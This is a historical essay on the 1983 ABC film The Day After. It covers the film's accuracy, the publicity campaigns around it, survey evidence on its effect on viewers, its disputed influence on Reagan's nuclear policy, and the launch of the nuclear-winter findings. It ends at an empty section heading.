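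Nicholas Meyer, the director, hoped to reach people who had turned on the television to watch a sitcom, rather than "preach to the converted". Overpeck records that as the broadcast approached, Meyer told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". Meyer used no music after the opening credits, to make the film feel more like real life. Local people played about 65 of the 80 speaking parts, according to The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality*.

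In the story, Soviet forces blockade West Berlin and then invade West Germany, and NATO uses nuclear weapons against them. Viewers never learn which side first launched missiles at the other's homeland. People in Lawrence, Kansas, see American missiles rising and realise that Soviet ones will arrive in about half an hour. After the attack, a surgeon from Kansas City works in Lawrence's overcrowded hospital until he becomes too ill from radiation to continue. Officials advise farmers to scrape off their contaminated topsoil, and soldiers shoot looters. Almost all the main characters are dead or dying by the end. About 100 million people watched on 20 November 1983, and ABC showed no commercials in the final hour.

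### How accurate was it?

Hume and Meyer were mostly right about the kinds of harm a nuclear war would do but understated how bad it would be. In the best-known sequence, people flash into skeletons and vanish, but only people very close to an explosion would die so quickly. Farther away, burns, flying glass and collapsing buildings would kill many more people, often slowly. Viewers saw relatively little of this, partly because ABC's executives and censors wanted no blood or other graphic effects, according to Film-Forward's *Television Event*.

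The film was also right that fallout could kill people who left shelter too soon. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth as strong as it was after one hour. A farmer's daughter who runs outside in the first days could receive a fatal dose, while going out two weeks later would be far less dangerous.

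The geography is more doubtful. The region's Minuteman missiles were in Missouri, mostly east of Kansas City, and the wind there usually blows from the west, so most of the fallout from an attack on them would probably have drifted away from Lawrence. But fallout from an attack on the Titan missiles around Wichita, to the southwest, could have reached the town.

If anything, the hospital scenes were too optimistic. The film's hospital runs short of supplies and its doctors fall ill, but it keeps treating patients for some time. One of Hume's government sources, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that the whole country had specialised facilities for 1,000 to 2,000 severe burn cases, while a single nuclear weapon could cause more than 10,000.

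A closing caption told viewers that the events in the film were "in all likelihood, less severe than the destruction that would actually occur" in a full nuclear strike on the United States. This was correct. The 1979 report cited estimates of 70 to 160 million American deaths from a large attack on military and economic targets. The film also left out nuclear winter, which Carl Sagan had begun to publicise three weeks earlier.

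Neither the caption nor the story indicated how likely such a strike was. In a Gallup poll taken at about the time of the broadcast, 40 percent of Americans already thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years, and 69 percent rated their chances of surviving one as poor.

### How the film became a national event

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze saw the film as free publicity. "ABC is doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue," one of them told *The New York Times*. They obtained advance copies, and from late summer they planned viewing parties in homes, churches and colleges. Ground Zero, a group that educated the public about nuclear war, distributed 200,000 viewing guides. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the day of the broadcast. The organisers worked hard to look like ordinary citizens,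 and one suggested using the American flag so that peace work would seem less unpatriotic.

Conservatives tried to discredit the film, often before they had seen it. Jerry Falwell, a television preacher, demanded equal airtime for supporters of deterrence. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria" and urged viewers to boycott the advertisers. ABC sold all its commercial slots, though reportedly for less than the $135,000 per 30 seconds it had wanted. The White House prepared its own publicity campaign. After a preview, White House official Hopkins (1983) warned in a memo titled *The Day After* that the film could significantly affect public opinion.

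ABC distributed half a million viewing guides, and the press reported at length on how the film might affect viewers psychologically. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, issued its first advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch alone. Education Week (1983) described questions one group was sending teachers for the next day's lessons, such as "How did it make you feel?"

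Forecasts of the audience for *The Day After* had ranged from 30 to 80 million viewers, and Overpeck thinks the controversy helped the film exceed them. Conservatives who attacked the film probably added to its audience.

### The *Viewpoint* discussion

Immediately after the film, ABC broadcast a live discussion on *Viewpoint*, a programme that usually examined television news. The network hoped the discussion would calm the uproar, according to Mecklin, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It ran without commercials (ABC News, 1983). The host, Ted Koppel, began by inviting viewers to look out of the window and telling them, "It's all still there" (*Full transcript*, 2016).

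Koppel first asked George Shultz, the secretary of state, whether the film showed the future as it would be or only as it might be. "Neither," Shultz replied. He said that American policy had prevented nuclear war for decades, and that the film supported Reagan's efforts to reduce the number of weapons, eventually to zero. Koppel asked him twice what citizens could do, and Shultz mostly recommended supporting the kind of arms reductions the administration had proposed.

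Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, called the film "simple-minded" because everyone already agreed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. He wanted to discuss how to prevent one, and asked, "Are we supposed to make policy by scaring ourselves to death?" This was a reasonable complaint about what the film left out. Robert McNamara, a former defense secretary, thought the film had started the right discussion. He proposed putting fewer warheads on each missile, so that neither side could hope to destroy the other's missiles by striking first. *Lessons from The Day After for New Cold Warriors* (2016), which reprints later parts of the discussion, includes more of his suggestions, such as withdrawing nuclear weapons from the front line in Germany, where commanders might feel they had to use them or lose them, and promising never to launch missiles merely because of a warning.

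Sagan told viewers that nuclear war would be much worse than the film showed, because even a small one could cause a nuclear winter. William F. Buckley, the founder of *National Review*, thought the film was meant to weaken the United States, but he called Sagan's claim "very good news". He argued that Soviet leaders would not launch a first strike if they knew it would destroy their own country. Sagan agreed. The prospect of nuclear winter could therefore be used to argue for deterrence as well as disarmament.

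Sagan wanted a nuclear freeze followed by deep cuts. He compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash with gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000, each worried about who was ahead. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, replied that very small arsenals could be less stable, since other countries might try to match them. Someone in the audience asked whether everything in the film could still happen under a freeze. Sagan replied only that a freeze would be a good first step.

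The programme included an exchange between Buckley and Sagan, so the critic Neil Postman was too harsh when he later complained that it had contained "no arguments or counterarguments". But a viewer who hoped to learn what to do about nuclear war would have heard several incompatible answers.

### What the surveys found

At least for opinions about policy, studies from the time of the broadcast mostly contradict the claim by Physicians for Social Responsibility that the film "had a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons" (*Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"*, 2018).

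The political scientist William Adams and his colleagues telephoned a national sample on the evening of the broadcast, interviewing 510 people before the film and 418 after it. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams 1984) reports no change in support for a mutual freeze, in opposition to disarming unilaterally, or in beliefs about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. These results rule out a large shift in opinion, but samples of this size can miss a small one. If 80 percent of people favoured a freeze beforehand, the survey would have reliably detected only a shift of more than about five points.

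Responses to one question did change. Before the film, 47 percent of those interviewed refused to say whether Reagan or Walter Mondale, a leading Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, compared with 58 percent afterwards. The researchers called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, meaning that people support their president when the country seems to be in danger. The increase is hard to attribute to chance, but there are other possible explanations. The film never makes clear who was to blame for the war, so some viewers may have concluded that it made little difference who was president. Some of those interviewed late in the evening may also have just heard Shultz's reassurances.

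In *Before and after the day after*, the same team (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) looked for changes in behaviour by examining how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement.

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman surveyed the same people before and after the broadcast. They found that news coverage of the film and conversations about it affected people more than the film itself did. The changes were mainly in how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and how much they knew about it, rather than in their attitudes to policy.

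In *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak found larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. By the second survey, people had nuclear war on their minds more, thought they had less chance of surviving one, and wanted less to survive. They also felt less able to help prevent a war through political action, yet more of them intended to try. This intention increased most among those who had watched the film. It may not have led to much action, since Crossen and colleagues found no sign of a new movement.

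Several smaller studies help to explain these results:

- **Arms control:** Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 university students a questionnaire eight days before the film and again ten days after it. Only those who had watched became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harm. Their views on arms control did not change.
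- **Non-viewers:** Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested 63 students before and after the film and questioned another 316 who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became somewhat more favourable to nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the publicity made non-viewers think about the subject without the film's images, but the result is odd enough that it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.
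- **Who watched:** In a University of Connecticut dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, watching the film had no effect, but people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. A survey that simply compared viewers with non-viewers afterwards might have wrongly credited the film with making people feel powerful.
- **Mood:** Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, tested 37 people just before and after they watched. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility also rose. Three days later, the 19 people who returned a final questionnaire were about back to normal. The men's anxiety had risen slightly less than that of men in an earlier experiment who watched a film about woodworking accidents.

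### Why the studies disagree

Adams asked mainly about policy and the risk of war, while Schofield and Pavelchak also asked about feelings, intentions and people's sense of their own influence. Someone can become much more frightened of nuclear war without changing their mind about a nuclear freeze. The film offered no evidence about what the Soviet Union wanted or whether nuclear superiority mattered, and Nelson and Slem found that students' views on arms control depended partly on their beliefs about both.

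The timing of the first interviews also mattered. Adams's team began a few hours before the broadcast, after weeks of publicity, so their survey could detect only what the film added. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier, so they measured the combined effect of the film and much of the publicity. This probably explains why many of the changes they found appeared in the whole sample and not only among viewers.

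Other news could also have worried people, whether or not they had seen the film. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles. But non-viewers in Nelson and Slem's study lived through the same publicity and news without becoming significantly more anxious, so the film itself probably frightened people too, at least among students.

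The studies also held their second interviews at different times. Adams's team interviewed people again the same night, before they had discussed the film at work or school. Daniel and colleagues found that moods recovered within three days, though about half of their small sample had dropped out by then. Fiske reported an increase in thoughts about nuclear war that lasted longer, though only for some weeks.

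Adams used the before-and-after method again with another ABC drama, *Amerika*, a 1987 series about a Soviet occupation of the United States. The series showed the occupying troops under a United Nations flag, and UN officials feared it would harm the organisation's reputation. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 49 percent of Adams's sample said before the series that the UN was doing a good job, and 50 percent of those questioned again said so afterwards.

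### Support for the freeze

In 1982, polls found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support was the same after the broadcast as before. Adams worked at that university, so this is probably his survey rather than separate evidence. *Time* reported another poll in which more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching.

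The film gave the freeze's remaining opponents little reason to change their minds. Hopkins said a freeze would leave both countries with thousands of warheads, so everything in the film could still happen. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right, and supporters had to argue that a freeze would lead to reductions.

The freeze campaign's main difficulty was turning broad support into votes. The House of Representatives had passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar measure on 31 October, three weeks before the film aired. The movement needed more people who cared enough about the freeze to base their vote on it. A rise in the issue's importance to voters might have helped, but it would have had to last almost a year, until the next national election. In November 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Mondale, who supported the freeze.

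### The expected panic

Psychiatrists had warned of a surge in suicides, according to The Bulwark. The Federal Emergency Management Agency added staff, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for the next day. ABC and other organisations set up telephone lines, some for distressed viewers.

The hotlines stayed mostly quiet. "We anticipated a panic," one operator in the Washington area said, but people seemed to have had "a thoughtful reaction". ABC reported about 1,000 calls to its switchboards, or about one for every 100,000 viewers, and most supported the film. The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them. The quiet hotlines are good evidence against the mass panic that people had predicted, but they don't show that nobody was upset, because most upset people would talk to family or friends first.

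Daniel and colleagues suggest that the publicity helped by preparing viewers and making clear that the film was fiction. They contrast the film with the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which supposedly convinced many listeners that Martians had landed. Historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic too.

The warnings about children also seem to have been partly misdirected. ABC had advised against letting children under 12 watch. Researchers who telephoned parents the night after the broadcast found that the film had not upset children much overall, and that older children were more upset than younger ones, probably because they better understood what it meant.

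## Did The Day After change Reagan's nuclear policy?

*The Day After* left Ronald Reagan "greatly depressed", but it probably didn't change his nuclear policy much. He had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for years, and he proposed the main idea of the INF Treaty in 1981. He did take a more conciliatory line towards the Soviet Union in the months after he saw the film. The film may have contributed, but so much else happened that autumn that nobody can isolate its effect.

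### What Reagan wrote and said

According to Craig, Reagan asked to see the film over his chief of staff's objections. He watched it on 10 October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "depressed". Writers who credit the film with changing his mind usually end the quotation there. Reagan also noted that ABC had not yet sold any of its 25 advertising spots, and that he could see why. He couldn't say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the country had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

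Like any supporter of deterrence, Reagan could have written that last thought before he saw the film. The entry suggests that, at least on that day, he took the film as a reason to continue his policy.

Reagan was more explicit in his diary on 18 November, two days before the broadcast. He called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would "take it over" and say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* quotes both entries, which fit its title better than they fit the popular story that the film changed his policy. But Reagan was planning a publicity campaign and may not have recorded everything he thought. In his entry for the day of the broadcast, he mentioned an Errol Flynn film he had watched that afternoon but not *The Day After*.

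Reagan played the film down in public. In *Interview With Garry Clifford and Patricia Ryan of People Magazine* (1983), he called it a "horror film" that apparently had "not had a lasting impact" and that gave viewers no idea what to do. He said on 6 December that if the film had any use, it might help people understand why he was trying so hard to reduce nuclear weapons.

In his 1990 memoir, *An American Life*, Reagan recalled a Pentagon briefing on the plan for nuclear war and wrote that the events it described resembled those in *The Day After*. He added that some people at the Pentagon still claimed a nuclear war was "winnable", and that he thought they were crazy. The film seems to have stayed with him and may have helped him picture what the briefers were describing. But he was writing seven years later, and he didn't say the film had changed his mind about whether a nuclear war could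 be won.

### The White House publicity plan

The government had tried to influence the film's script. Overpeck records that the Defense Department would cooperate only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war, so the film-makers made the film without its help.

By November the White House wanted to use the film. On November 3, Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, wrote to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers, recommending that Meese and Reagan watch it as soon as possible. Hopkins was apparently unaware that Reagan had seen it more than three weeks earlier. If the film had given Reagan new ideas about nuclear policy, Hopkins hadn't heard about them, even though he was working on the response to it.

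Hopkins drafted a five-minute television address for Reagan to give just before the broadcast. In it, Reagan would have acknowledged the horror of nuclear war, blamed the Soviet Union for the lack of an arms agreement, rejected the freeze and offered missile defence as a source of hope. Reagan never gave the address, and left Shultz, his secretary of state, to respond on ABC after the film.

Hopkins also drafted a newspaper article telling conservatives not to mock the script, attack ABC, complain about left-wing bias, deny that nuclear war was possible or quibble about how much damage it would do. He wanted them to treat the film as proof that nobody could win a nuclear war, and to move on to discussing how to prevent one.

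In *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, a study of the executive branch's response, Hänni (2016) finds that the administration largely followed this approach. It took unprecedented care not to attack the film or its producers in public, and it worked with private conservative groups to promote deterrence and arms control talks. Hänni judges that the campaign succeeded in shifting the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to its prevention, where conservatives had stronger arguments. That is plausible, since the discussion after the broadcast was mostly about prevention, though Kissinger would probably have raised the subject without White House prompting. The administration was using the film to promote policies it already had.

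### Reagan's views before the film

Meyer says that Reagan came to power believing the United States could win a nuclear war and that the film changed his mind. This account is hard to reconcile with the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1976 | Reagan warns the Republican convention about nuclear missiles |
| 18 November 1981 | He proposes that both sides give up intermediate-range missiles |
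| March 1982 | He watches a simulated nuclear attack on the United States |
| 17 April 1982 | He says in a radio address that nobody can win a nuclear war |
| 8 March 1983 | He calls the Soviet Union an "evil empire" |
| 23 March 1983 | He announces SDI |
| 1 September 1983 | The Soviet Union shoots down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people |
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds the exercise Able Archer 83 |
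| 18 November 1983 | Reagan attends the briefing on the nuclear war plan |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* |
| 23 November 1983 | Pershing II missiles reach West Germany; Soviet negotiators leave the Geneva talks |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on the Soviet Union |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit ends without an agreement |
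| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty in Washington |

Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in his radio address of April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film. In the same address, he told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Later accounts, such as one on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, often quote the version he gave to Congress in January 1984, which can make the sentence look like a result of the events of the previous autumn.

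Reagan had political reasons to say such things in 1982, because the freeze movement was growing quickly. That spring the press also reported on Pentagon guidance for "prevailing" in a long nuclear war, so critics could reasonably doubt him. His private conduct is better evidence. More than twenty years later, Thomas Reed, an aide on the National Security Council staff, published an account of Reagan watching the opening of the March 1982 exercise in the White House Situation Room. In Reed's account, Reagan looked on in stunned disbelief as red dots marking Soviet nuclear strikes spread across a map until they covered the country. If Reed remembered correctly, Reagan had seen the destruction of the United States simulated well before he saw The Day After.

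In July 1983 Reagan handwrote a draft letter to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, asking whether arms reductions could be a first step towards eliminating all nuclear weapons. His national security adviser persuaded him to remove the question. Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that even the "evil empire" speech expressed hope for the eventual elimination of nuclear arsenals.

Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but he also supported building more weapons because he expected the Soviet Union to negotiate seriously only with a stronger opponent. At most, *The Day After* could have made him want abolition more urgently.

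### The case for a reversal

The best-known argument that Reagan changed course in late 1983 comes from the political scientist Beth Fischer's 1997 book *The Reagan Reversal*. On 31 October 1983 Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, described the Soviet Union as the greatest threat to American and world security. On 16 January 1984 Reagan said that the greatest threat to both countries was the possibility of nuclear war, and he stressed their shared interests. Fischer concluded that Reagan himself had changed after the destruction of the airliner, *The Day After*, the war-plan briefing and the Soviet response to Able Archer. In her account, these events stirred his existing hatred of nuclear weapons. She preferred this explanation to the alternatives that he was preparing for an election or that his advisers had taken control of policy.

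Fischer is right that Reagan's tone changed and that he helped change it. The new policy also came more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't explain it. But her dates weaken the case for the film's influence. Reagan watched it on 10 October, three weeks before the speech by Dam that she cites as an example of the old policy. In the meantime he invaded Grenada, and the deployment of missiles in Europe went ahead as planned. Dam may not have known what Reagan was thinking, and a president can take time to act on an experience. Even so, the events of mid-November fit the timing of the change better than the film does.

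The briefing was one of those events. Reagan called it "a most sobering experience" in his diary for 18 November, and noted that the Chiefs had been working on the plan for two years at his request. So he would have had the briefing even if ABC had not made the film.

In a Hoover Institution article, a reviewer of Fischer's book doubts there was any reversal. Reagan began the January speech by saying the United States had rebuilt its defences, and only then offered cooperation. The reviewer sees this as the next step in a strategy Reagan had described since the 1970s: build military strength first, then negotiate. This is persuasive about Reagan's long-term aims, but a plan to negotiate eventually doesn't explain why he started in January 1984 rather than a year earlier or later.

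Reagan's shift toward negotiation may have begun before the film. In January 1983 he signed a directive that made negotiation one of three aims of his Soviet policy, along with resisting Soviet expansion and encouraging change inside the Soviet Union. In February he met privately with the Soviet ambassador for about two hours. *Cold War Termination*, an encyclopedia article from American Foreign Relations, describes him as already somewhat flexible that spring, when Shultz and the hard-liners were giving him conflicting advice.

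Reagan also had practical reasons to speak when he did. A European security conference opened in Stockholm on 17 January, the day after the speech, and Shultz was about to meet the Soviet foreign minister there. The first new American missiles had just arrived in Europe, so allied governments wanted to show their voters that Washington was still willing to talk. Soon afterwards, on 29 January, Reagan announced his campaign for re-election. He would have had good reason to give such a speech even if he hadn't seen the film, though this doesn't mean he was insincere.

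The interview of 6 December also suggests that Reagan changed less than "reversal" implies. He said he didn't regret the phrase "evil empire" and repeated that the Soviet Union was a source of evil. He didn't disown the phrase until he visited Moscow in 1988. By December 1983 he seems to have thought that Soviet leaders might be frightened as well as dangerous, which gave him a reason to talk to them even though he thought no better of their system.

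### Able Archer and what Reagan believed

In Able Archer 83, NATO headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in a European war. In the dramatic version of events, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first, and Reagan sought better relations when he learned how close the two sides had come to war. Kaplan (2021) defends this version in *Apocalypse Averted*.

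Miles, a historian, argues that the exercise brought nobody close to war. He traces most of the evidence for a crisis to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and checks it against Soviet-side records and interviews. The Warsaw Pact's intelligence services knew the exercise's script in advance, and an East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Some Soviet forces had gone on alert, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have been most alert. The Soviet Politburo discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November. RYaN, the computer system said to have convinced Moscow that an attack was coming, was still a research project, and its designers didn't settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

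According to Kaplan, American documents released in 2021, after Miles published his 2020 article, show that a Soviet air commander ordered preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons and that crews loaded nuclear bombs onto several aircraft. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against raising the alert level in response. The Soviet preparations were more dangerous than the routine precautions Miles describes, but they don't show that leaders in Moscow expected an attack. Kaplan goes further than his evidence when he writes that those leaders thought the exercise was real.

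Miles's main finding is about what Soviet leaders believed, so Reagan could still have been alarmed by a crisis that never happened. Miles accepts that some people in the West may sincerely have thought there was one. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, recalled that Reagan had the Soviet reaction on his mind while travelling in Asia from 8 to 14 November, according to the National Security Archive (2013). McFarlane also recalled that he showed Reagan Gordievsky's reports a few days after the exercise, and that Reagan read them with "genuine anxiety".

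McFarlane was speaking many years later and may have compressed the events. British concerns led American intelligence agencies to study the Soviet reaction. Their main study, produced in May 1984, concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect a war soon. Reagan's diary is better evidence of his state of mind, but it doesn't mention the exercise. On 16 November 1983 he discussed with Shultz how to set up a direct channel to Moscow outside the bureaucracy. Two days later he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. The following June he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to meet their leader to find out.

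These entries are evidence against a large role for the film. Reagan's stated reason for contacting Moscow was that Soviet leaders feared an American attack. *The Day After* gave viewers very little idea of what anyone in Moscow was thinking, so it probably didn't convince him of that fear. Able Archer, the shooting down of the airliner or something Shultz told him may have.

### From the January speech to the INF Treaty

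Reagan proposed the main idea of the INF Treaty almost two years before he saw *The Day After*. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the planned American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles, an offer known as the "zero option". Moscow refused. Some of Reagan's officials reportedly liked the offer because they expected a refusal, but the 1987 treaty was based on the same basic bargain.

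The main change in between was in the Soviet position. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed this as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Before the Reykjavik summit that October, senior American officials doubted that Gorbachev would offer much new, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*. He arrived with sweeping proposals, and the two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear arsenals. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused, according to The Nation's *October 11, 1986*. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to treat intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI, and the two governments finished the treaty within ten months.

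There is no good reason to credit *The Day After* with Gorbachev's decisions, since he had a weak economy and an expensive arms race to deal with and would have wanted an agreement anyway. Communist leaders did know of the film. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, mentioned it to visiting members of Congress in January 1986 while discussing arms control, and Soviet television showed it in 1987.

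The historian Lawrence Wittner gives more credit to public pressure. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, he argues, partly from interviews with people who served under Reagan, that American officials listened to critics of the arms race. Antinuclear groups promoted *The Day After*, but the film probably added little to any influence the movement had on Reagan's government. The protests had been growing since well before 1983, and the film hardly changed public support for a freeze.

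The film could most plausibly have mattered by strengthening Reagan's resolve. In 1987 Kissinger and former president Richard Nixon publicly criticised the proposed treaty, and another Republican president might have listened to them. Reagan's memory of the film may have made it slightly easier for him to ignore them. But his known remarks about the film come mostly from 1983, when he used it to defend the policy he already had. Without *The Day After*, he would very likely have signed much the same treaty at about the same time.

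### The story of the telegram

Many accounts of the film's influence include a telegram that Reagan supposedly sent to Meyer after a summit with Gorbachev. It read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." If Reagan had sent it, it would be the best evidence that the film affected the treaty.

The story seems to have started with Meyer. In November 2003 he told the *Lawrence Journal-World*, the newspaper of the town destroyed in the film, that Reagan's administration had sent him the telegram when Reagan signed the treaty at Reykjavik. He got the place of the signing wrong, as he does again in his later essay. Other writers then wrote that Reagan himself had sent the telegram. In 2010 Meyer told the film magazine *Empire* that the telegram was a myth, and that the sentiment came from a friend's letter to him.

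Meyer also says the Joint Chiefs of Staff sat through a screening "like they were turned to stone", which he heard from someone he knew who was in the room. The story may well be true, but it describes only how the Chiefs looked while they watched. In the later essay, Meyer leaves out the telegram and relies on Reagan's diary instead, mentioning the president's shock but not the deterrent.

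## How did nuclear winter reach the public and governments, and what did they do about it?

Nuclear winter reached the public through a planned publicity campaign, about eight weeks before the scientific papers behind it appeared. The campaign helped bring about congressional hearings, official reports and more money for research, but there is no good evidence that it changed American nuclear strategy. It may have mattered more in Moscow, although the evidence is mostly what Soviet leaders said years later.

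### The campaign

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires started by a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated how much the smoke and dust would cool the ground. Their paper became known by their initials, TTAPS. Most Americans would have recognised only Sagan, who had presented the television series *Cosmos*.

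| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1983 | Organisers of a planned Washington conference hire a public relations firm |
| 22–26 April 1983 | Almost 100 scientists review the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| 30 October 1983 | *Parade* publishes Sagan's article |
| 31 October–1 November 1983 | The Washington conference presents the findings |
| 23 December 1983 | *Science* publishes the TTAPS paper and a companion paper on biology |
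| Winter 1983–84 | *Foreign Affairs* publishes Sagan's essay on policy |

*Parade*, which had pushed for the hotline in 1960, came free with Sunday newspapers. More than 10 million Americans received it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, while Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, puts its circulation at 30 million. The conference, which included a television link with scientists in Moscow, opened on the day the Senate rejected the nuclear freeze, so the nuclear winter campaign came too late to affect that vote.

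The organisers, backed by private foundations and environmental groups, hired Porter & Novelli Associates to publicise the conference. Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article, puts the cost of the campaign at $100,000, citing an interview with the firm's chairman. ABC had hoped to charge more than that for one 30-second commercial during *The Day After*. The firm sought coverage in *Parade* and on Phil Donahue's talk show. Its chairman thought the invasion of Grenada a few days earlier had helped, because the military restricted reporters there and they came home needing another story.

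### What *Parade* told its readers

In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) told *Parade*'s readers that a 5,000-megaton war would lower land temperatures to minus 25 degrees Celsius and keep them below freezing for months. Even 100 megatons, less than 1 percent of the world's arsenals, could produce cold and dark almost as severe if the bombs burned cities. He concluded that the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low" and that there seemed to be "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species".

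He acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have overlooked something that would make the effects milder, but said that, judging from past experience, further harmful effects were more likely. He added that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results and seemed to agree on the overall conclusion. In their *Science* paper *Nuclear Winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) called the same results "necessarily imprecise" because the physical quantities were uncertain and a war could take many forms.

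The 100-megaton case was probably the most misleading part of the article. Martin points out that it involved 1,000 bombs, chosen and aimed to burn many city centres. By Sagan's figures, each was about eight times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A 100-megaton war against mainly military targets would have burned few cities and caused little cooling, at least according to the models of 1988, but a reader could easily have concluded that any war of that size would freeze the planet.

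The claim about extinction came from the companion paper, whose lead author was Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*. He and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, mainly considered a 10,000-megaton war, twice the size of the TTAPS baseline. They wrote that "the possibility of the extinction of *Homo sapiens* cannot be excluded". Martin found that they raised this possibility only in their summary and conclusion and never explained how the last survivors would die. His counterexample is Tasmania, an island in the far south with hydroelectric power, a modest population and many sheep. Smithsonian magazine wrongly attributes the line about extinction to the TTAPS paper, which Sagan also co-wrote and which appeared alongside the companion paper.

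Ehrlich had used extreme cases in much the same way in 1968. This time he had a group of well-qualified biologists with him. He also gave no date, so events could not prove him wrong as they had before.

### Publishing in a magazine first

Smithsonian magazine reports that *Science* had accepted the TTAPS paper before Sagan went to the press. The April meeting had also given outside scientists a chance to find mistakes, and comments on the draft led to a correction. According to Martin, the group had got the density of smoke wrong by a factor of two. It also changed the size of its baseline war from 10,000 to 5,000 megatons, and together the two changes left the predicted climate the same. A critic could fairly wonder whether the group had chosen the new baseline to preserve its result.

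Sagan defended publicity by arguing that the danger was urgent and that the people at risk had a right to know. Officials already knew something about it. Portside, reposting a National Security Archive briefing, reports that a longer version of the TTAPS paper had circulated privately for months. In August 1983 scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory finished their own internal study, which found that a superpower war could cause mass fires and cooling. Sagan's fame also helped inside the government. Three of the TTAPS authors worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections to the work.

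Critics replied that launching a campaign before publication damages honest inquiry. For almost eight weeks, scientists who had not seen the draft had to respond to a magazine article without being able to check its calculations. *Reason* magazine compared the arrangement to an attempt to manipulate the stock market. Some critics favoured arms control. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes the president of the Council for a Livable World, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, calling the publicity the "worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember.

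Sagan hardly needed to publish eight weeks early to respect the public's right to know, since no government was about to make a decision that depended on the finding. If the organisers had held the conference in late December, readers could have had the magazine article and the paper in the same week. But waiting would probably not have spared Sagan most of the attacks. Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the hydrogen bomb and SDI, would have objected to the conclusions wherever they appeared.

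The conference's organisers also failed to keep science apart from policy. They had excluded nuclear strategy from the programme, but the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a first strike would now be suicidal. Sagan said this was a policy question that he did not want to discuss at length. When Nader pressed him, Sagan replied that "Nation A" would very probably commit suicide by launching an effective first strike on "Nation B", even if B never fired back.

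### The threshold argument

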